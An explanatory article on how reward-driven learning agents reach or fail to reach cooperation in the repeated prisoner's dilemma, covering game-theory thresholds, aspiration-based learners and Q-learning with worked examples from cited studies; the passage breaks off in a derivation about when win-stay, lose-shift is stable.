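# How reward-driven AI agents learn to cooperate and compromise, and how that cooperation fails

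## Repeated games and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that led to high rewards. Most of the theory deals with a single agent in a world that follows fixed rules. When two such agents interact repeatedly, the world each one faces is no longer fixed, because its reward depends on what the other does, and both keep changing their behavior. Some pairs end up cooperating, taking turns or settling on a middle outcome, although nobody programmed them to. In other pairs, the agents punish each other indefinitely, or one gains at the other's expense.

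Explaining why requires some theory of learning and some game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Researchers in both fields have repeatedly studied one small game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the player's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
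|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names, also used in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments. T = 4 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 the reward for joint cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for joint defection, and S = 0 the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 4), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

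In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the player gets 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The partner has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

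People played the repeated prisoner's dilemma before the game had that name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher devised the game and persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

### Why repetition changes the answer

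Suppose the two players will meet again and neither knows which round is the last. (If both knew, the argument for defection would apply to the last round, hence to the one before it, and so on back to the start.) How much the future matters depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is the weight of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. It can represent the players' patience or the probability that there will be another round. Experimenters usually produce it in the second way, using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues.

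Now let both players use grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. Two players who stick to this earn 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1−γ).

A player who cheats collects 4 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 4 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second:

3/(1−γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1−γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3.

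In general, cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). Here, cheating gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in every later round, so only a fairly impatient player should be tempted. At γ = 0.2, cheating is worth 4.25 points and cooperating 3.75, while at γ = 0.5, cheating is worth 5 and cooperating 6.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this complicates computer experiments, because the researcher chooses the discount factor. A researcher who finds defection at one discount factor and cooperation at another may have measured only the threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

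### Four strategies, and too many equilibria

Grim trigger is one of a few strategies that come up often. Each depends only on the previous round, so a short table defines them completely (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
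| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last action after a high reward (4 or 3) and switches after a low one (1 or 0).

The strategies punish defection differently, which affects how patient the players must be. Against tit-for-tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating instead of defecting permanently, for payoffs of 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this beats steady cooperation whenever γ is below (T−R)/(R−S). With the more common payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, that threshold is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger, because tit-for-tat punishes for only one round. With 4, 3, 1, 0, both thresholds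 are 1/3.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players quickly return to cooperation after one of them defects alone. The defector earns 4, so it defects again, while the other player earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Compared with cooperating throughout, the defector gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in the next, so defecting is worthwhile only if γ is below 1/2.

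Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, asked which strategies of this kind survive when both players learn. The previous round has four possible outcomes and a strategy picks one of two replies to each, so there are sixteen deterministic strategies. In their model, the players take turns working out the best reply to each other's current strategy. A strategy survives if it is the best reply to itself after every possible previous round. Only three of the sixteen survive over any range of discount factors γ: always defect at every γ, grim trigger when γ is above 1/3, and win-stay, lose-shift when γ is above 1/2.

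Tit-for-tat, despite its success in the tournament, fails once one player has defected alone. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting forever, and a player would do better to let one defection go unpunished and return to cooperating. (With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the only exception is γ = 1/3, where all the relevant options tie.) The earlier threshold for tit-for-tat still holds, but it covers only play that stays in mutual cooperation from the start, and a learner that experiments will depart from that.

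Cooperation can be stable, but so can mutual defection and many outcomes in between. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, can see each other's moves and share a random signal, practically every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. These pairs include 3 points each, but also 3.6 a round for one player and 1.05 for the other. Economists have called this an "embarrassment of riches". Knowing only that two agents reached an equilibrium therefore gives us almost no information about their payoffs. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their memory and patience as well as on the learning rule. For example, an agent that cannot remember the last round can sustain only mutual defection.

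People face the same choice among equilibria, and theory alone does not predict what they do. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how often players cooperate in the opening round. One set of their estimates uses payoffs that are, up to a change of scale, exactly 4, 3, 1 and 0:

| Chance of another round | Cooperation in the first repeated game | Cooperation in the fifteenth |
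|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 81% |

The three rows start close together but move far apart as players gain experience, which looks like learning. About half the players in the middle row still defect, even though it is well above the threshold of 1/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that high cooperation arises only when cooperating remains a good choice even for someone quite unsure what the partner will do.

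### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent repeats a loop, often for many thousands of rounds. It observes its situation, which in the repeated dilemma may be just the two moves of the previous round, and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps what it has seen to an action. The environment returns a reward and a new situation. The agent then adjusts its policy, or the estimates behind it, without being told which action was right.

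The simplest adjustment keeps a running estimate of what an action pays:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If an agent with α = 0.1 expects 3 from cooperating and receives 0, its estimate falls to 2.7. With α = 0.9, the estimate would fall to 0.3, and one bad round would erase nearly everything the agent had learned before. A low rate averages over many past rounds, which helps when rewards are noisy but makes the agent slow to adjust when its partner changes its behaviour.

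The agent also has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, or it may settle on the first thing that worked tolerably well. In the repeated dilemma, exploration alone is not enough. An agent stuck in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat partner earns 1 a round. If it tries cooperating once, it earns 0 in that round and benefits only in the next, when the partner cooperates in return. An agent that judges actions by their immediate reward will therefore rate cooperating as worse than defecting. Methods such as Q-learning deal with this by adding to each reward an estimate of what the next situation is worth, discounted by γ.

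### Reward against expectation

In the formula above, the difference between the reward and the agent's estimate determines how the estimate changes. The sign of the reward has no effect by itself, although people often describe reinforcement learning in terms of positive and negative feedback. For example, a payoff of 1 lowers the estimate of an agent that expected 3 but raises the estimate of an agent that expected 0.

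It follows that the zero point of the scale is largely arbitrary. Subtract 2 from every payoff in the dilemma, so that 4, 3, 1, 0 become 2, 1, −1, −2. Mutual defection now looks like a penalty, but the threshold for grim trigger is still 1/3, because it depends only on differences between payoffs. More generally, adding a constant c to every reward in an endless discounted game raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1−γ). The ranking of policies stays as it was, and so does the best one. (The game does have to be endless. If an agent's own actions could end it early, a bonus in every round would be a reason to keep playing.)

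In practice, the shift can still hurt learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three situations in which one step earns a reward of 3 and the other two earn nothing. At γ = 0.8, the values of the three situations are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The differences between the values, which are all that matter for choosing an action, hardly change, but the agent must now also learn a shared offset of about 100. When Naik and colleagues added a constant to all the rewards in a problem, standard methods did much worse, while methods that subtract the average reward were unaffected.

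Adding a constant to every payoff changes the behaviour of one kind of learner, which compares each payoff with a fixed aspiration level. It repeats its last action if the payoff was above that level and moves away from that action if the payoff was below. With the level at 2, mutual cooperation (3) counts as a success and mutual defection (1) as a failure, so the agent has a reason to keep cooperating after the first and to stop defecting after the second. Adding 3 to every payoff puts all four outcomes above the level, so two such agents will repeat whatever they did first, including mutual defection. If 3 is subtracted instead, no outcome counts as a success.

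### When the partner is learning too

If the partner's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the partner is part of the environment. Against tit-for-tat, for instance, the agent only needs to know its own last move, because the partner will copy it. At γ = 0.6 the best policy is to always cooperate, which has a value of 7.5 when the partner starts by cooperating. Q-learning reliably finds such policies, provided that it tries every action in every situation often enough and its learning rate is suitably tuned.

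If the partner switches to always defecting, the policy of constant cooperation earns 0 in every round until the agent unlearns it. The agent's estimate of 7.5 was accurate for the partner's old behavior, but cooperating is now worth 1.5 at best, while defecting is worth 2.5. This is called non-stationarity, meaning that the best action keeps changing because the partner is changing too. It happens all the time when both agents learn at once, since each one's progress makes the other's experience out of date. The proofs that single-agent methods converge assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed. That assumption is false with two learners, and collecting more data does not solve the problem.

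Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort the ways an agent can handle a partner whose behavior changes into five categories, from least to most sophisticated. The agent can ignore the changes and treat the partner as fixed. It can forget old experience quickly, so that its estimates reflect the partner's current behavior. It can prepare replies to a known set of partner types, or build a model of the partner from what it observes. In the most sophisticated category, the agent reasons about a partner that is reasoning about it.

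An agent in the first of these categories is a naive learner: it improves its own reward and treats the partner as part of the environment. Two naive learners keep adapting to each other's changing behaviour without intending to. A partner that deliberately chooses its actions to influence what the learner learns is more dangerous. It can make cooperation the learner's best reply while keeping most of the gains for itself, a strategy known as extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes extortion as the optimal way to play against a naive learner. It also names non-stationarity and the choice among many equilibria as the two main obstacles to learning with others. In its experiments, agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection.

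Researchers often get around a shortage of partners with self-play, which trains an agent against copies of itself. Self-play takes few resources, and the partner improves along with the agent. But the score measures only how well the agent does with its copy. An agent that earns 3 a round this way may have learned to reciprocate, or it may cooperate with everyone and lose badly to a defector. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing agents with partners from outside their training, including agents from separate training runs, which exposes conventions that only the original pair shares.

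### Compromise and taking turns

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0, the good outcome is for both players to cooperate in every round. But in many real conflicts, only one party at a time can have what both want. A compromise in these conflicts is an outcome that both parties prefer to no agreement, though it may not be either's favourite.

In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues studied human players in a simple repeated game. Two drivers make the same trip every day and choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, it clogs up and each gets 0 points. If only one takes the freeway, that driver gets 300 and the other loses 100. If both take the side road, each loses 200. The freeway is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so in a single round both take it and get 0. Each driver would most like to have the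 freeway alone every day. The compromise is to alternate, which gives each of them 300 one day and −100 the next, an average of 100.

Pairs often found this solution, but slowly. In one typical run of 300 rounds, steady alternation began only after about round 220. The players had to discover the pattern through exploration, coordinate their turns, and discourage a partner who tried to skip a turn on the side road. Helbing and colleagues expected turn-taking wherever the two unequal payoffs add up to more than twice the payoff for acting alike, and simultaneous cooperation elsewhere. Some prisoner's dilemmas meet this condition and others don't. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, alternating yields an average of 2 a round, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. A pair of learners that settles into alternating has therefore compromised but earns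 less than it could. To reproduce their drivers' behavior, Helbing and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning model based on win-stay, lose-shift, which relied on trial and error and a memory of past payoffs, without planning.

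## A learner that repeats what satisfies it: the Bush–Mosteller model

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player switches after one bad round. In 1955, Bush and Mosteller published a more gradual rule from psychology, in which the player cooperates with some probability and each payoff raises or lowers that probability. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied the rule to pairs of learners in social dilemmas in 2002. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated their model and explained much of its behavior.

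A player following the rule uses its own last action and payoff, and ignores what its partner did or earned. It also does not forecast the future, so the discount factor plays no role.

### The update

After each round, the player compares its payoff with its aspiration level A and scales the difference to a number between −1 and 1, called the stimulus:

s = (payoff − A) / d

Here d is the distance from A to whichever of the four payoffs lies furthest from it. The player then adjusts p, the probability of the action it has just taken, using a learning rate l between 0 and 1:

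- if s is positive, new p = p + l × s × (1 − p)
- if s is negative, new p = p + l × s × p

The factors (1 − p) and p shrink the steps as p approaches 1 and 0, respectively, so p stays between 0 and 1. The other action has probability 1 − p.

This example uses an aspiration level of 2. Flache and Macy (2006) chose this level in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange* because it is the average payoff when both players choose at random. The payoffs furthest from it, 4 and 0, are both 2 points away, so d = 2. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 therefore produce stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The example also uses a learning rate of 0.5, and both players start out cooperating with probability 0.5.

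| Outcome | Stimulus | What changes | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 for each | Cooperating rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.625 for both |
| Both defect | −0.5 for each | Defecting falls by the same amount, to 0.375 | 0.625 for both |
| One defects alone | 1 for the defector, −1 for the cooperator | The defector's defecting rises to 0.75; the cooperator's cooperating falls to 0.25 | 0.25 for both |

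When both players defect, each gets 1 point, which is below its aspiration of 2, so both become more likely to cooperate. When only one defects, both become less likely to cooperate, because the defector is satisfied with the result and the cooperator is dissatisfied.

With these numbers, the same pattern holds at every starting probability. Each player closes a quarter of the gap between its current probability of cooperating and 1 when the two moves match, and halves that probability when they differ. Two players who start with equal probabilities therefore always have equal probabilities.

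### How a lucky run turns into lasting cooperation

From 0.5, all four combinations of moves are equally likely, and the average of the new probabilities is 0.4375. So the pair drifts downward at first. If both players cooperate with probability p, the average change per round works out to

l × (1 − p) × (0.5 − p − p²).

The average drift is zero at p ≈ 0.37, upward below that level and downward above it. The pair therefore tends to hover around 0.37, where each player earns about 1.73 a round. That is more than the 1 from mutual defection but well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

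The pair escapes by luck. Six matching rounds in a row raise each player's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.91, and the chance of such a run is about 6%. Both players will then probably cooperate in the next round, which raises the probabilities further. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players who each cooperate with probability 0.9 have a 44% chance of never defecting again. Macy calls this process stochastic collusion. The players cannot plan or communicate, but a chance run of matching moves leads them into cooperation that reinforces itself.

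Even when each player cooperates with probability 0.95, that probability falls on average. Both cooperate about 90% of the time, which raises it to 0.9625, but when only one defects, it drops to 0.475 for both players, and these rare large falls outweigh the frequent small gains. After each run of mutual cooperation breaks down, though, another can start, and eventually one never ends. With these payoffs and an aspiration of 2, the pair converges to certain cooperation with probability 1.

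Pairs can take a very long time to settle into cooperation, depending on the learning rate. When Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs at a rate of 0.5, nearly all were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, the probability of cooperating was still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds. Raising that probability from 0.37 to 0.9 takes seven matching rounds in a row at the higher rate and 59 at the lower one. A low learning rate helps a single agent average out noisy rewards, but it also makes cooperation harder to reach in this model, because cooperation depends on lucky streaks.

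### Aspirations that are too low or too high

All of this depends on an aspiration between 1 and 3. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2012) divides aspirations into five ranges according to which payoffs satisfy the player. An outcome can lock in only if it satisfies both players.

| Aspiration level | Satisfying payoffs | What can lock in |
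|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Anything, including one player exploiting the other |
| Between 0 and 1 | 4, 3, 1 | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| Between 1 and 3 | 4, 3 | Mutual cooperation only |
| Between 3 and 4 | 4 | Nothing, since only a lone defector gets 4 |
| Above 4 | None | Nothing |

If aspirations are too low, the players accept a bad outcome. When Izquierdo and colleagues set the aspiration to 0.5, about 30% of pairs ended up in permanent mutual defection, even though both players started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating. Aspirations that are too high leave the players dissatisfied even with a good outcome. At 3.5, the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation is a small failure, so each round of it makes the players less likely to cooperate again. By the average-drift calculation, the pair stays at about 43% cooperation indefinitely.

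Mistakes cause trouble even at a good aspiration level. Izquierdo and colleagues added "trembling hands", a small probability that a player takes an action it did not intend. If each player slips once in 1,000 rounds, a pair in steady cooperation has a lone defection about every 500 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.5, each slip halves both players' probability of cooperating, but they usually recover quickly. At 0.25, a slip lowers that probability by only a quarter, but recovery typically takes many rounds. Lock-in is then temporary, and how much time the pair spends locked in depends on the error rate.

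With the aspiration at 0.5, mistakes do more damage. One accidental defection can lead a cooperating pair toward mutual defection, because the defector is satisfied with its 4 and the victim is dissatisfied with its 0. If one of two defectors cooperates by accident, it earns 0 and goes straight back to defecting. To escape mutual defection, both would have to cooperate by accident at the same time. In the simulations, mutual defection was the only outcome that appeared to survive small errors over the long run.

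### Against a partner who always defects

Suppose the partner defects in every round, and the learner has the good aspiration level of 2. The learner can earn only 0 or 1, both less than 2. It therefore becomes less likely to repeat whatever it just did, and never settles on cooperating or defecting.

The average drift shows roughly where it hovers. With probability p the learner cooperates, gets a stimulus of −1, and lowers its probability of cooperating by l × p. With probability 1 − p it defects, gets a stimulus of −0.5, and raises that probability by l × 0.5 × (1 − p). The two effects balance when

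p² = 0.5 × (1 − p)²,

which gives p = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41. The learner therefore cooperates about 41% of the time and earns 0.59 a round, when it could get 1 by simply defecting. The defector earns 4 × 0.41 + 1 × 0.59, or about 2.24. (The estimate ignores random fluctuations, which at a learning rate of 0.5 shift the cooperation rate by only about a percentage point.)

A long history of cooperation doesn't protect the learner from a partner who switches to constant defection, and it barely slows the learner's reaction. If the learner was almost certain to cooperate, its probability of cooperating drops to about 0.5 after one round and then fluctuates around 0.41. It never reaches the correct reply, which is to always defect. It has a milder version of this problem against a partner who always cooperates. Payoffs of 3 and 4 both satisfy it, so it may settle on cooperating for 3 and never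 discover that defecting would give it 4.

Lowering the aspiration to 0.5 would fix the problem with the defector. A payoff of 1 would then satisfy the learner and 0 would not, so it would settle on defecting. But two learners with that aspiration can get stuck in mutual defection, because the payoff of 1 satisfies them both. No fixed aspiration both protects the learner from a defector and guarantees cooperation with another learner, since that protection depends on the learner being satisfied with 1.

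### Letting aspirations move

An obvious remedy is to let experience set the aspiration. In the usual version, the player moves its aspiration a fraction h of the way toward each new payoff:

new A = (1 − h) × A + h × payoff

When Flache and Macy let aspirations move toward recent payoffs in their simulations, cooperation still formed but no longer lasted. After a player earns 3 for a long time, its aspiration approaches 3, so that payoff is barely rewarding and any lower payoff is more disappointing. Aspirations also fall during mutual defection, which can make it tolerable for a while. Eventually the lower aspirations make a payoff of 3 attractive again, and in the simulations pairs were able to return to cooperation.

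Cooperation can depend on how quickly aspirations adjust. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) studies players who switch actions only after a payoff below their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs and occasionally receive a small random shock. If the updating is slow enough and the shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. This is a much stronger prediction than the folk theorem's, which allows almost any outcome.

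*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) explains what holds cooperation together. It starts with two cooperating players whose aspirations are near 3. If one tries defecting, the other soon defects too. Mutual defection disappoints both, so they tend to return to cooperation, following the same steps as two win-stay, lose-shift players. This might look like deliberate punishment, but neither player has any notion of punishment. The mechanism requires the same two players to keep meeting. If the defector moved to a new partner after each round, someone else would suffer the disappointment, and the defector would keep gaining.

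Moving aspirations can also help a pair escape mutual defection after one player makes a mistake, as Tanabe and Masuda describe. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, h = 0.1, and both players always repeat a satisfying action and always switch after an unsatisfying one. They have been defecting for so long that both aspirations have settled at 1. Then player 1 cooperates by accident.

| Round | Player 1: move, payoff (aspiration) | Player 2: move, payoff (aspiration) |
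|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake, 0 (1.00) | Defects, 4 (1.00) |
| 2 | Defects, 1 (0.90) | Defects, 1 (1.30) |
| 3 | Defects, 4 (0.91) | Cooperates, 0 (1.27) |
| 4 | Defects, 1 (1.22) | Defects, 1 (1.14) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 3 (1.20) | Cooperates, 3 (1.13) |

The accident gives player 2 a payoff of 4, which raises its aspiration enough that the next payoff of 1 disappoints it. Player 2 then cooperates, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4. By round 4 both aspirations are above 1, so mutual defection satisfies neither player and both switch. From then on they cooperate, and their aspirations rise toward 3. Tanabe and Masuda's condition for this escape is (P−S)/(T−P) < (1−h)², which with these payoffs means that h must be below about 0.42. If aspirations adjust faster than that, the effect of the 4 fades too soon. Without any mistakes, the pair would stay in mutual defection, so noise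 makes cooperation possible here, although it breaks up cooperation when aspirations are fixed.

Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration*, tested such learners with a steeper stimulus in place of the proportional one, s = tanh[β(payoff − A)], where a higher β means a sharper reaction. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, pairs cooperated most of the time when β was above about 2.7 and aspirations moved slowly. At that β, a payoff just 1 point from the aspiration produces 99% of the maximum stimulus, so the player behaves almost like win-stay, lose-shift with a moving threshold. Cooperation became high within 100 rounds and held up fairly well even when players made mistakes 10% of the time. Macy and Flache's gentler stimulus produced much less cooperation once aspirations could move.

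The moving aspiration largely solves the problem of playing against a constant defector. The learner's aspiration sinks to about 1, defecting becomes satisfactory, and the learner earns about 1 a round, the most it can get. Against a constant cooperator it earns more than 4.5 of a possible 5, because its aspiration climbs past 3 and cooperating no longer satisfies it. Its starting aspiration stops mattering if h is above about 0.03 in a game of 1,000 rounds. Against an unfamiliar learner that reacts only weakly to payoffs, it cooperates little but avoids being exploited.

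The learner still falls short against tit-for-tat. The best reply is to always cooperate, which earns 3 a round, but Masuda and Nakamura's learner cooperates only about half the time and earns about 2.5. A single mistaken defection is enough to cause trouble. It earns the learner 5, so the learner defects again. Tit-for-tat retaliates, both earn 1, and the learner switches to cooperating just as tit-for-tat copies its last defection. The learner gets 0 and goes back to defecting just as tit-for-tat copies its cooperation, so it gets 5 again. The payoffs 5, 1, 0 repeat until another slip breaks the cycle. Each move is a reasonable reaction to the last payoff, but the learner can't connect its defection with the retaliation a round later. Q-learning, which can learn win-stay, lose-shift for itself, can make that connection.

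### The same rule in groups of people

Economists have fitted learning models of this kind to human experiments, but most of the models predicted too little cooperation in the repeated dilemma. Izquierdo and colleagues credit Erev and Roth with a remedy in 2001, which was to let players learn which whole strategy to use, including tit-for-tat. The later algorithm S# also does this. But the simple rule can reproduce a pattern seen in groups of people without this addition.

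In experiments where each person plays with several neighbors at once, people tend to cooperate more after more of their neighbors cooperated, a pattern called conditional cooperation. Often it is "moody," meaning that people respond to their neighbors' moves if they themselves cooperated in the last round but largely ignore them if they defected. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, asked whether aspiration learners would behave this way even though they cannot see their neighbors' moves.

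Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 learners on a 10-by-10 grid, each playing with four neighbors for 25 rounds. A learner had to make the same move toward all four and received the average payoff. The possible payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, aspirations were fixed, and learners took the wrong action 20% of the time. Over 1,000 simulations, the researchers recorded how often learners cooperated after different numbers of neighbors had cooperated.

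Moody conditional cooperation appeared reliably when the aspiration was between 0 and 1 and the learners were reasonably sensitive to payoffs. In that range, a defector keeps defecting because it earns at least 1 whatever its neighbors do, which always exceeds its aspiration. A cooperator's satisfaction depends heavily on its neighbors, since it earns 0 if none of them cooperates and 3 if all four do. At an aspiration of 2, the pattern disappeared, and learners surrounded by defectors cooperated more after defecting than after cooperating, which is the reverse of what people do.

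The aspiration level that best matches how people behave in groups is lower than the one that leads pairs of learners to cooperate. The lower level makes the learner resemble grim trigger, with some noise, and cooperation in these simulations fell over roughly the first 20 rounds, as it does in the laboratory. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to behave this way as protection against free riders, who make up between 2.5% and 33% of participants in some group experiments. The patterns persisted when up to half of the simulated population always defected, and they also appeared in a game where four players choose how much to pay into a common pot.

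This is weaker evidence than a statistical fit to individual choices. Ezaki and colleagues looked for settings that reproduce the general shape of published results, and a different rule could produce the same shape. Cimini and Sánchez had already obtained moody cooperation from a learning model that resembled win-stay, lose-shift, although Ezaki and colleagues object that the model's structure practically guaranteed the result. Ezaki and colleagues' own comparisons rule out two simpler explanations, because neither a noisy grim trigger without learning nor a rule that keeps adjusting contributions in whichever direction was last rewarded reproduced the human pattern.

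*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) used the same rule to explain when keeping the same neighbors helps people cooperate. Simulated players stood in a ring, and a player who cooperated lost 1 point per neighbor and gave each neighbor 2 points in some simulations and 6 in others. When each player had two neighbors and the benefit was 6, players cooperated more if they kept their neighbors than if everyone's positions were shuffled after each round. With a benefit of 2, keeping the same neighbors made little difference. Both results agree with experiments on people. The effect held over a fairly wide range of aspiration levels, so it does little to show which level people use.

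## Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A Q-learning agent, unlike an aspiration learner, can connect a defection with the retaliation one round later. Watkins and Dayan set out the algorithm in 1992.

Sandholm and Crites (1996) described an early test of Q-learning in this game in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They considered the algorithm well suited to playing an unknown opponent because it needs no model of its environment and can learn during play. Most earlier research had involved either a single agent or several agents whose rewards rose and fell together. When two of their Q-learners played each other, they seldom reached high levels of cooperation. Much of the later work examines when such pairs do reach them.

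### Eight numbers and one update

An agent that remembers one round can find itself in four situations: both players cooperated, only the partner defected, only the agent defected, or both defected. It can cooperate or defect in each, so it keeps a table of eight Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation and then always choosing the action that looks best. After every round, the agent changes one entry:

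new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)]

- s is the situation before the round, and a is the action the agent took.
- r is the payoff it received.
- s′ is the new situation, made up of the two moves just played, and max Q(s′) is the higher of the two Q-values there.
- γ is the discount factor and α the learning rate, as before.

Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.6, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. After a round of mutual defection, the agent values cooperating at 2.5. It cooperates and gets 0 because the partner defects once more. If the agent has already learned that the new situation is worth 7.5, because the partner will cooperate next, the bracketed term equals 0 + 0.6 × 7.5 − 2.5 = 2. The value of cooperating rises by 0.1 × 2 to 2.7, even though the round's payoff was 0.

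The agent usually takes the action with the higher Q-value, but with a small probability ε it explores by choosing an action at random. This rule is called ε-greedy.

### From constant defection to cooperation

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners who start out always defecting can learn to play win-stay, lose-shift. The result requires that both players use the same Q-table and that its starting values are optimistic, meaning higher than what the players' current behavior earns.

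The following example satisfies the conditions of the proof. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.6 and no exploration. The players have both just defected, and defecting has the higher value in the Q-table in all four situations.

| | After both defected: value of cooperating / defecting | After both cooperated: value of cooperating / defecting | What the players do next |
|---|---|---|---|
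| Start | 3 / 4 | 5 / 6 | Defect every round |
| After round 27 | 3 / 2.998 | 5 / 6 | Alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection |
| After round 37 | 4.34 / 2.998 | 5 / 4.92 | Cooperate every round |

Both players defect at first because they start with an estimated value of 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Each round of mutual defection earns them only 1 point, so the estimate for defecting falls toward 2.5, the discounted value of earning 1 point every round forever. After 27 rounds it drops below 3. Neither player has cooperated yet, so the estimate for cooperating is still 3, and cooperating now looks better.

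The players then cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, where defecting has a value of 6 and cooperating has a value of 5. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift. Both players use the same table, so they defect together after mutual cooperation, and each gets 1 rather than the 4 a player gets for defecting alone. This lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation, and ten rounds of alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection bring it below 5.

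From round 38 on, both players always cooperate. Neither has ever defected alone, so defection is still the table's preferred action after a round in which only one player defects. This makes their full strategy win-stay, lose-shift. The value of continued cooperation then climbs toward 7.5, the discounted total of 3 points a round forever.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting values. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection had started at 2, the value of defecting would have settled at 2.5 and the players would have defected forever. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 4 instead of 5, they would have stayed in lose-shift and averaged 2 points a round. In general, the players leave constant defection only if the first value starts above P/(1−γ), here 2.5. They leave lose-shift only if the second starts above (P + γR)/(1−γ²), here 4.375, which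 is the discounted value of receiving 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on.

Bertrand and colleagues also proved that if α and ε are small enough, a pair that explores reaches a cooperative policy with high probability in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. But they count lose-shift as cooperative, even though two players who follow it cooperate only half the time.

### When win-stay, lose-shift is stable

Reaching the policy is of little use if continued learning then undoes it. Against a partner who plays win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection gains T−R in that round and costs R−P in the next, when both players defect, before cooperation resumes. Cooperating throughout is therefore better if γ × (R−P) > T−R, which rearranges to

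γ > (T−R)/(R−P).

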